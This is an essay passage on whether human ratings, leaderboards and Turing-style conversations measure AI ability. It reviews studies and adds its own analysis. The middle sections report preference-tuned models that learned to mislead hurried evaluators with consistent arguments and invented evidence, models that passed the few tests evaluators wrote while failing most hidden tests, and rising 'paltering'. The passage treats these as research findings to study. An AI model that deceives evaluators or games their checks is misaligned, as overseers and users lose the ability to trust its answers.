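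The gold model was also fitted to human preferences, so a high gold score indicates approval, not truth. The experiment shows that training a model against an imperfect copy of the raters can eventually lower their approval of its replies. People would probably notice replies that went wrong this way. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup could not capture a different problem, in which raters choose a reply that only appears to be what they want.

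*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's replies, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the original experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not identify an explicit law for its effect. Researchers can therefore still describe the decline's general shape better than they can estimate how much human data would prevent it.

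### Learning ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice when a model has acquired another model's manner but little of its knowledge. They trained much weaker models on ChatGPT's replies, taken from conversations people had posted online, a research collection and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The models learned by imitation, without a reward model, but the experiment raises the same question about human ratings.

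The researchers asked 71 crowd workers to compare the imitators' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without telling them which model wrote each reply. Three workers judged each pair. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31. The model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it. A smaller version fell from 17 to 10. The imitators did not improve on any benchmark the researchers used, including tests of programming and general knowledge.

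Training brought the imitators' style much closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. That was almost as often as two of ChatGPT's own replies matched in this respect, which was 83% of the time. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had done, but the content was completely wrong.

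The fall from 20 to 15 may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The benchmark requires an exact match with a short answer, so a model that has learned to chat may be marked wrong for phrasing the right answer differently. Gudibande and colleagues mention a tension between conversational training and the benchmarks. When they trained the 13-billion model on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, its score rose to 27, though some of that gain could come from learning the expected format. Even if format explains part of both changes, the general imitators remained well below ChatGPT on this task, where the crowd's ratings had suggested they were nearly equal.

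The crowd workers had no particular expertise, and the researchers had already removed programming and non-English requests because the workers could not judge them reliably. Using GPT-4 as the judge did not help much, since its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd's. *Style Outweighs Substance* later reported that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of progress.

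### When people accept wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference tuning itself makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, a second model wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

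The researchers tuned the first model with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar answers and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. The next table gives the results before and after tuning. Its last column shows the likelihood ratio of an evaluator's approval as evidence that an answer is correct. This is an upper limit, calculated as if evaluators accepted every correct answer.

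| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' mistakes | Wrong answers accepted | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

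The rates for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so the two rates are based on the same questions. In the first setting, the evaluators made mistakes 58.5% of the time after tuning, which is worse than random guessing.

Before tuning, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence. In one case, it started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After tuning, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The evaluators made at least as much effort after tuning as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the story model, and they spent 558 seconds on the tuned model's programs, compared with 540 on the untuned model's.

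### A reward model that had not read the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found that the training setup made misleading arguments unusually rewarding. They inspected the code and found that the reward models were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. Without the story, the reward models couldn't determine which option it supported, so they could reward little except how plausible the argument sounded.

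During training, the model was given only the beginning of each story. Chandna and his colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened texts contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated 86 to 88% of them as insufficient. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the tuned model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time and then gave arguments for it.

The researchers gave both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and told the model to reason before answering. Tuning then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story explains most of the improvement, but the newer model or the reasoning also had some effect.

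Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, where the effect on the results is less clear. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. The original researchers replied that they had withheld the story deliberately because real raters often lack the time to check a long text.

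That reply is reasonable for some kinds of work, but the original paper presented its method as standard practice and did not mention the restriction. The human results still show that a model trained by a judge who cannot check its answers may learn to fool people who have the evidence but little time. They are much weaker evidence of how often commercial training has this effect. The corrected experiment shows that the same sort of reward model, when given access to the facts, can make a chatbot more accurate.

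*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives separate evidence that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After tuning, more than 80% of replies received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the tuned model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with literally true statements). These measures describe how a model writes, so they don't show whether its underlying abilities declined.

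### Chatbot Arena and the effect of style

Chatbot Arena applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole chatbots, converting visitors' votes into a score for each. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported more than 240,000 votes after the first several months. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the scores were influencing judgements about billions of dollars of investment.

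In August 2024, the site's organisers investigated why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high while Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they corrected the scores for reply length and for markdown, the formatting that produces headings, bold text and lists. The ranking changed, and the organisers concluded that style had a strong effect on it.

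The correction adds style differences to the Bradley–Terry formula, alongside the differences between models. Suppose one model writes longer replies than another and wins 60% of their comparisons, a lead of about 70 points on the site's scale. If, across all the site's votes, that much extra length normally raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60% between otherwise evenly matched models, length explains the entire lead and the corrected scores are equal.

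In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone. On the Arena website, they caution that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go with better answers. Length may go with better answers too. If a longer reply won because it included a necessary step, the correction would remove some real quality along with the style. Even a perfect correction for style would leave confident mistakes that voters did not notice.

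### Two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison quotes, said "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this was above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download.

The organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", as Willison recorded. They published more than 2,000 of that model's contests, added the downloadable version to the rankings and changed their rules. On 12 April, The Decoder (2025) reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

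If the customisation mostly changed the model's manner, its effect resembles that of a persona prompt, since two versions with similar abilities received very different ratings. Outsiders can't be sure, because Meta may have changed more than the manner. The drop in rank may also exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring models often had almost the same score, as The Decoder noted. On the Arena's scale, a model that wins 57% of its comparisons with another leads by only about 50 points, and many competitors can fit within that gap.

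### Private tests and selective publication

Even when people vote honestly, a ranking can mislead if companies choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of the Arena, found that companies tested many versions privately, 27 in one case, and published only the best. If the scores of equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

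The study also found that the site showed companies' closed models to voters more often than open ones, which gave those companies more data about what voters liked. Landgrebe and Smith quote its conclusion that these practices lead to "overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics".

LMArena disputed some of the study's figures. The study put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, whereas LMArena gave the official figure as 40.9%. The disagreement affects the claim that closed models dominated the site, but not whether companies can gain by publishing only their best result. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and said it planned improvements.

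Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a leaderboard of this kind shows how convincing ordinary users find a model's answers to everyday questions, and not how well the model would do on long tasks with serious consequences. This is their interpretation, and they did not measure how closely the scores track ability. Singh, Nan and colleagues, the critics who studied the site most closely, are more hopeful. They say that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if organisers do it properly.

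### When ratings and ability rise together

Human ratings can follow ability quite well when the models compared have had similar training in conversational style. Gudibande and colleagues gave the same kind of imitation training to models of different sizes, and the larger models did better on both human ratings and benchmarks. But when they gave a single model more imitation data, its ratings soon levelled off, and its benchmark scores stayed about the same or fell.

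A leaderboard may likewise be informative about two models whose makers put similar effort into manner, and misleading about two whose makers did not.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded their models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the story questions, the training had not rewarded good explanations, and the evaluators often said they were unsure. Anyone relying on the evaluators' ratings would have missed much of the improvement.

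### People who cannot check the answer

Preference tuning most affects the judgements of people who lack the expertise, time or facts to check what they are judging. The crowd workers who compared ChatGPT with its imitators may have lacked the expertise. The evaluators who read the stories had the facts but only three minutes to find them, and the reward model was not given the story.

A partial check is less useful when training has already rewarded the model for passing similar checks. The students who judged programs could run them, and before the model was tuned they accepted fewer wrong answers than the people who judged the story questions. But they tended to write a few simple tests, much like those used to reward the model. In one example, the original program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first one an evaluator tried. The tuned program passed every test the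 evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. It was also harder to read, so the evaluator was less likely to find the fault by reading the code.

Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models can also mistake a more convincing model for a better one. Ordinary users are often in a worse position, because they ask a chatbot about a medicine or a contract when they don't know the answer. They can tell whether the reply was polite and easy to follow, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that it was right.

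## What conversation could show about a perfect imitator

A more careful judge would have caught many of the wrong answers that hurried evaluators accepted. But a machine could in principle imitate people so well that no judge, however expert or patient, could tell it from a person by talking to it. Although no such machine exists, imagining one helps to separate what a conversation can show about a system from what it can't.

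### A machine that replies exactly as people do

People give many different replies to the same message, so a perfect imitator has to give each reply as often as people do. A conversation's context is everything written in it so far. If 3% of people would reply "not much" in a certain context, the machine replies "not much" in that context 3% of the time, and the same goes for every other reply and context.

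The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its replies, each given what came before. If these probabilities are the same for the machine as for a person, every transcript is equally likely to come from either, whatever the interrogator asks, and a judge can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

This machine would have every functional ability that people show in text. If 40% of people would solve a problem, 40% of the machine's replies to it would be correct solutions. This applies even to problems the interrogator has just invented, because the machine matches people in every context, not only in those that resemble its training data. If its earlier replies in a conversation could only have come from a chemist, it would solve chemistry problems as often as chemists do. It would also make the same mistakes as people, equally often, so it would be much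 worse than a calculator at long multiplication.

Nobody could confirm through conversation that a real system met this standard, because there are far too many contexts to try. Even if someone could, they wouldn't know whether the machine produced its replies by the same inner process as a person.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types that conversation's second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with those three sentences. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.

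If the programmers stored replies in the proportions in which people give them, the machine would match people exactly for an hour. No conversation of that length could show whether a witness was a person thinking about the questions or a machine looking up the answers.

Block used "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason. Functional intelligence is different because it is defined without reference to the inner process. The table would solve any problem that people can solve in a typed conversation, including one the interrogator had just made up, until its hour ran out.

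Block supported his view with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly but may have no skill at all. A game against a single opponent would expose him, whereas no typed question would expose the table within an hour of conversation.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table obviously lacks intelligence. If researchers had a working computer model of a human mind, they could convert it into such a table automatically, without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott suggests that the table might then be an "optimized" version of the original program, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan. Block, by contrast, held that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident,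 because its processing is so elementary. Talking to the machine could not settle this disagreement, since both sides expect it to give the same replies.

### A table too big to build

Block considered the objection that nobody could build his machine. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

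That is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly, but a much weaker one to anyone who treats successful conversation only as evidence of intelligence.

Shieber calculated the longest conversation that a table filling the universe could cover. Every additional bit in a conversation doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover. He put the universe's storage capacity at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, enough for conversations of about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the table would run out after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even with 10¹²⁰⁰ bits of storage, it would run out within five minutes.

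Such a store would also be too wide to search in time, since no signal travels faster than light. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, found that this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds of conversation. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could keep up a conversation for less than six seconds.

An interrogator tries only a few of the possible conversations, so a small table might pass by luck. Shieber used a sampling argument to show that this is unlikely. If a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible tests, the probability that it does so in more than 75% of k randomly chosen tests is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests.

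Any real machine that keeps up an unrestricted conversation for several minutes, in test after test, must therefore be working out replies that nobody stored. Shieber says that this defeats only Block's argument and that some other argument against the test might succeed. Block suggested that a fairly small table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions. The calculation also assumes that the interrogator might ask anything, but small talk is more predictable, so stored replies would last longer there. Finally, the calculation does not show what the machine does instead of looking up replies. A language model might rely on shortcuts that work for most questions and fail for others, and researchers may have to look inside it to find out.

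### How often a judge can be right

Real systems match people only approximately. The total variation distance, d, measures how far apart two distributions of transcripts are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

Consider a judge who faces one witness, equally likely to be a human or a machine, and who knows exactly how probable each transcript is from either source. The judge's best strategy is to choose the source that makes the transcript more probable. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the resulting error rate, ½(1 − d), which means that

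highest possible accuracy = ½ + d/2

If d is 0.1, even this ideal judge is right only 55% of the time.

A judge who can compare a human transcript with a machine transcript may do slightly better. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) puts an upper limit of ½ + d − d²/2 on a detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random machine text as more machinelike than a random human one. Picking out the machine from a pair is the same task, so a judge's accuracy is limited to 59.5% when d is 0.1. The formula also gives the smallest d that would allow an observed accuracy. Reversing the verdicts on GPT-4.5 with its persona gives an accuracy of 73%, so if the two conversations in each game are treated as independent, d must have been at least about 0.27, which is far from perfect imitation.

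People may fall far short of the ideal judge. Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, asked 67 students who had taken game theory to tell professors' game-theory problems from GPT-5's. Another model had rewritten all the problems in the same style, and the students earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Their average accuracy was 50.9%, and no individual did reliably better than chance. Yet statistical classifiers that used nine features of the problems and their solutions were right 67 to 70% of the time. An accuracy of 67% requires a d of at least 0.34, so the two sets of problems were not nearly identical, even though the students could not reliably tell them apart.

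### Small differences over many replies

A machine that is hard to detect from one reply may be easier to detect from a hundred. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers use in preference tuning, is useful here because it adds up across replies, even when later replies depend on earlier ones. It compares how probable a reply is from a human and from the machine, averaged over human replies. A divergence of 0.01 nats means that a human reply is typically only about 1% more probable from a human than from the machine.

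Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies to AI-written text, turns the total divergence D into a limit on the total variation distance:

d ≤ √(D ÷ 2)

The table shows the limits if the divergence averages 0.01 nats per reply.

| Replies | Total divergence | Highest possible d | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 nats | 0.07 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.1 nats | 0.22 | 61% |
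| 100 | 1 nat | 0.71 | 85% |
| 200 | 2 nats | 1 | 100% |

These figures are upper limits on a judge's accuracy. At 200 replies the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer excludes any result. If the divergence came from many small, independent clues, an ideal judge would be right about 59% of the time after 10 replies and 76% after 100. Real judges would do worse because they don't know the exact probabilities.

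Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, are optimistic about detection because they show that a judge with enough independent samples can detect any difference between human and machine text. They estimate that the number of samples needed grows with 1/d², where d is the size of the difference, so a difference half as large takes about four times as many samples to detect. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) calls the independence assumption "unnatural", although Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version of their result for dependent samples.

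Because replies in a conversation depend on one another, more replies may not give the judge more evidence. For example, a machine might choose a character at the start of each conversation and play it perfectly, but choose nineteen-year-olds slightly too often. The judge can learn the witness's character from the replies, but nothing else that helps show whether the witness is a machine. If the machine's distribution of characters differs from the human one by 0.1, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 55%, even after a thousand replies.

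### Low averages and rare contexts

The ceilings in the table hold only if the divergence averages 0.01 nats over the judge's own conversation. An interrogator who asks unusual questions may find a much larger divergence than an average measured in ordinary conversations.

Since the divergence in a context is never negative, an average of 0.01 nats allows up to 1% of contexts to have a divergence of 1 nat or more. For example, suppose a machine matches people exactly except in the 1% of contexts that contain a certain kind of problem, which people solve 90% of the time and the machine solves 25% of the time. The divergence in those contexts is about 0.95 nats, so the average over all contexts is just under 0.01 nats.

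If the interrogator asks one such question and guesses "human" when the answer is correct, they will be right 82.5% of the time. With three such questions, an ideal judge would be right about 91% of the time. But if each exchange had only a 1% chance of including such a question, an ideal judge would be right about 72% of the time after 100 exchanges, which is less often than after asking one such question deliberately.

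Pretraining can easily leave such gaps. Its average penalty equals the unpredictability of the human text plus the model's divergence from that text, so lowering the penalty lowers the average divergence. But the average weights each context by how often it occurs in the training data, so a serious weakness in a rare context adds very little to it. *Uncertainty in Authorship* describes convergence on human text as the goal of training language models. That is fair for pretraining, but post-training often moves a model away from human text.

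A low average does not show that a machine has any such weakness. The divergence might be 0.01 nats in every context, and then no question would be much better than any other. Even if the machine does have a weakness, the interrogator has to find it. Schnell points out that an interrogator can choose each question based on earlier answers, whereas someone examining a finished essay has only the words on the page. This helps most when the interrogator has some idea of where the machine is weak.

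### Detecting a machine and detecting a missing ability

A judge can recognise a machine by any difference from people, including differences unrelated to ability. Block noted that an intelligent machine might have a "machinish" style that a good judge would spot. A chatbot that says it is an AI is easy to detect, however capable it is.

In the experiment by Golub and colleagues, the strongest clue to a problem's source was the ratio of words in its solution to words in the problem. The ratio was higher for the professors' problems, which seem to require more reasoning for each sentence of setup. That may make them better for teaching, but it does not show that GPT-5 could not solve them or write similar ones.

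Some features that AI detectors use are poor evidence even of whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by people writing in English as a second language as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors had been responding partly to predictable wording, which is common in the writing of people with a limited vocabulary.

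A machine that imitates people closely must also solve problems about as often as they do. If its replies in a certain context are within a total variation distance of 0.1 of people's, its success rate there is within 10 percentage points of theirs. For example, if people solve a problem 90% of the time, the machine must solve it at least 80% of the time. A large distance does not imply a lack of ability, because the machine may differ from people only in style or may solve more problems than they do.

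Detecting a machine and detecting an ability also require different likelihood ratios. The first compares machines with people, and the second compares systems that have the ability with systems that lack it. Suppose that 0.1% of people, 50% of chatbots that can do the mathematics and 1% of chatbots that can't would answer a question with a correct proof under neat headings. Such a reply would be 500 times as likely from a capable chatbot as from a person, so the judge would have good reason to think the witness was a machine. It would also be 50 times as likely from a capable chatbot as from an incapable one, which is strong evidence that the machine can do the mathematics.

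## Questions that can still separate ability from imitation

The correct proof in that example was strong evidence because chatbots that can't do the mathematics rarely produce one. To test an ability, an evaluator needs questions that a system without it would usually get wrong, even if it imitates people very well. Such questions exist, but most become less useful once developers know about them.

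### A familiar puzzle with a changed condition

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. The wolf will eat the goat if the farmer leaves them alone together, and the goat will eat the cabbage. He takes the goat across first, goes back for the wolf, brings the goat back with him, takes the cabbage across and then returns for the goat. So many books and websites print this solution that a system could give it without working anything out.

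Now suppose that the wolf ignores goats but eats cabbages, and everything else stays the same. Anyone who recites the usual solution will take the goat first and leave the wolf to eat the cabbage. The farmer has to take the cabbage first and then follow the old pattern with the cabbage in the goat's place, which takes no more reasoning than the original puzzle.

Suppose 95% of systems that can reason about such puzzles solve the original, and so do 95% of systems that can only recite. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help tell the two kinds of system apart. If 90% of the systems that can reason solve the altered version, but only 10% of those that can only recite do, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of reasoning.

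*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The altered versions kept the structure of the reasoning but changed superficial details and the solutions. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often confidently repeated the memorised solution or gave reasons that no longer fitted the puzzle.

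*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports a similar gap between genuine riddles, which need an inventive answer, and "riddle riddles", which sound like riddles but should be taken literally. For example, "What has hands but can't clap?" is a riddle about a clock, while "What has hands and can clap?" is a plain question about a person. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the riddle riddles, and all nine did worse on the second kind.

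The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the genuine riddles. Given the first 40% of a riddle's text, some models completed as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The models that remembered more riddles were better at answering them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This suggests they were recalling answers, but a stronger model might both remember more and reason better, and nine models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

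The mistakes on riddle riddles may not be recitation either. A model that recognizes a riddle's phrasing and looks for a trick is reasoning, though badly. The models did give literal answers more often when the question was literal, but still not often enough. To detect recitation specifically, an evaluator should therefore check whether the wrong answer is the right answer to the original puzzle.

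Altered puzzles are only useful tests while they are new. If enough people write about the cabbage-eating wolf online, systems will be able to recite that solution too. Developers could also train a model on thousands of random alterations of river puzzles. A model that could then solve any new one would have a real skill at river puzzles, but that skill might not extend to anything else, as Chollet argued about skill in general.

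### Why a few questions are enough for people

People pass exams by answering a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could have asked. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why passing is usually good evidence that a person understands the subject, but may be much worse evidence that a model does. It argues that people misunderstand things in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single example exposes the mistake.

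To make this precise, they consider all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each text x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. People's actual interpretations, right and wrong, form a set F. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S with this property:

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

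A person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one question in the keystone wrong. Suppose people hold only three views about haiku: that the lines must have five, seven and five syllables, that they must have five, eight and five, or that any three-line poem will do. Asking whether a particular five-eight-five poem is a haiku is then a keystone by itself, because only people who hold the first view, which is correct, will say no.

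A model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does. It could correctly say that a poem of five, eight and five syllables is not a haiku, but accept any sonnet that mentions a frog as one. It would then answer the keystone question correctly while having the wrong interpretation of the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the villages of painted façades that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside.

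This is also a reason Dennett's quick-probe assumption could be right about people but wrong about language models. A few questions are enough only if they rule out all the misunderstandings the candidate might have.

Mancoridis and colleagues show that human keystones are valid for models if models can interpret concepts only in the ways people do. This condition is stronger than necessary, because questions also work if they rule out every misunderstanding that models actually have, whether or not people share it. An evaluator who knew these misunderstandings could write keystones for models, but nobody has a complete list of them, and the list may change with every new model.

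The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They first asked the models to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to decide whether something was an example of the concept, to write an example, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They were wrong in a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no decisions, where random guessing would be wrong half the time.

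In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme. A person who made this mistake because they didn't understand rhyme probably wouldn't spot it so easily.

Asking more questions of the same kind helped only a little. When the researchers also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, its performance on ten further examples improved modestly. We would expect this if models had many unusual misunderstandings and each extra question ruled out only a few.

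The results depend on the assumption that people who can define these concepts can also use them. Mancoridis and colleagues defend it with examples of mistakes they think no such person would make, rather than with a comparison group of people. Their defense is convincing for rhyme but less so for psychology, where the models had to identify biases in Reddit posts and experts supplied the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would still disagree about whether a particular post shows it.

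The models also varied widely in how consistent they were. The researchers asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03. These models are now much older than the leading ones, so the failure rates may no longer apply. The argument about keystones does not depend on those rates, so evaluators still have a reason to ask a model first to define a concept and then to use it.

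### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Some questions have answers that anyone can check, so an evaluator can ignore the chatbot's manner. In one task, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to construct games in which certain players had a strictly dominant strategy, an option that gives its player a better result than any other, whatever the other players do. A program could then mark the answers.

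Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a two-player game in which only the first player has a strictly dominant strategy, and it gives this answer. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| | Second player: left | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: up | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| First player: down | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |

Four comparisons confirm that the chatbot's answer is correct. The first player does better with "up" whether the second plays left (3 against 1) or right (2 against 0). The second player does better with "left" if the first plays up (2 against 1), but with "right" if the first plays down (3 against 0). If the chatbot had written 0 instead of 2 as the second player's payoff in the top left cell, "right" would have been dominant for the second player, and the answer would have been wrong while looking just as much like a textbook example.

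This game is easy to construct, so a correct answer is evidence of only modest skill. Evaluators can use the same method with much harder problems, as long as checking an answer remains easier than finding it. A timetable for 300 exams may take days to devise, but a program can quickly confirm that no student has two exams at the same time.

The form of the answer matters as much as the difficulty of the problem. A system that guesses gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so a correct answer can have a likelihood ratio of at most 2. If the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999,999, a random guess is right one time in a million, and the ratio can be as high as a million. Providing as much evidence with yes-or-no questions would take about 20 of them, even if every guess were independent. Shortcuts can often bring a system near the right answer, so evaluators should give no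 credit for being close.

Even a low success rate can be impressive on problems that imitation alone would almost never solve. The system that solved five of 700 open Erdős problems succeeded less than 1% of the time, but this may be better evidence of mathematical ability than GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in the Turing test, because a system that could only write like a mathematician would probably solve none of the problems.

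It is debatable whether this is still a conversational test. The evaluator and the chatbot communicate in words, but the chatbot can pass without anyone finding it humanlike, intelligent or convincing. The wrong sum in Turing's sample dialogue would help a machine pass as human in his test, but an evaluator checking the addition in this one would mark it wrong.

Conversation can still help an evaluator choose the next question. After a correct answer, the evaluator can change a condition, ask for a second solution or ask which step would fail if a particular number were different. Turing's imaginary examiner asked follow-up questions like these about a sonnet, and they would expose a memorised proof just as well. The method is as flexible as an oral examination but does not depend on the examiner's impression of the candidate.

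Answers that are easy to check also have weaknesses. A system may have already seen the answer, as happened with the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. It may also succeed by trying many times. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct by luck and a company makes 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of getting at least one right. Anyone who sees only the successful attempt will greatly overestimate the system. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance how many answers they will accept. If the system itself checks its attempts and submits only one that works, persistence is a legitimate way to solve the problem, and the success counts as functional intelligence.

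### Keeping material out of the training data

Another way to prevent imitation is to give a system nothing to imitate. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner used this idea in their AI Consciousness Test. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes and criticises the test.

The test is meant for a highly capable AI that communicates through a single chat terminal. Its developers keep it off the internet and limit what it learns about the world, especially about consciousness and neuroscience. Examiners then ask it about ideas that people grasp easily, such as swapping bodies or living on after death. One sample question is whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. Schneider thinks people understand these ideas because they are familiar with their own experience. If the AI also understands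 them without being taught how people talk about them, the best explanation is supposed to be that it has experiences of its own, though failing the test would not show that it has none.

The AI needs to know enough to understand the questions but not enough to fake the answers, which is difficult to arrange. To ask it about ghosts, the examiners would have to explain what a ghost is, and a clever system might work out the rest. Udell and Schwitzgebel say that a suitable AI without consciousness would have to be able to talk intelligently about a film in which people swap jobs, but struggle when asked about *Freaky Friday*, in which a mother and daughter swap bodies.

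Today's language models are nowhere near this balance, and filtering their training data would be hard. Suppose a collection has ten billion documents, and one in 1,000 discusses consciousness. A filter that removed 99.9% of those would still leave 10,000. It would also leave every novel in which a character daydreams, faints or feels like somebody else.

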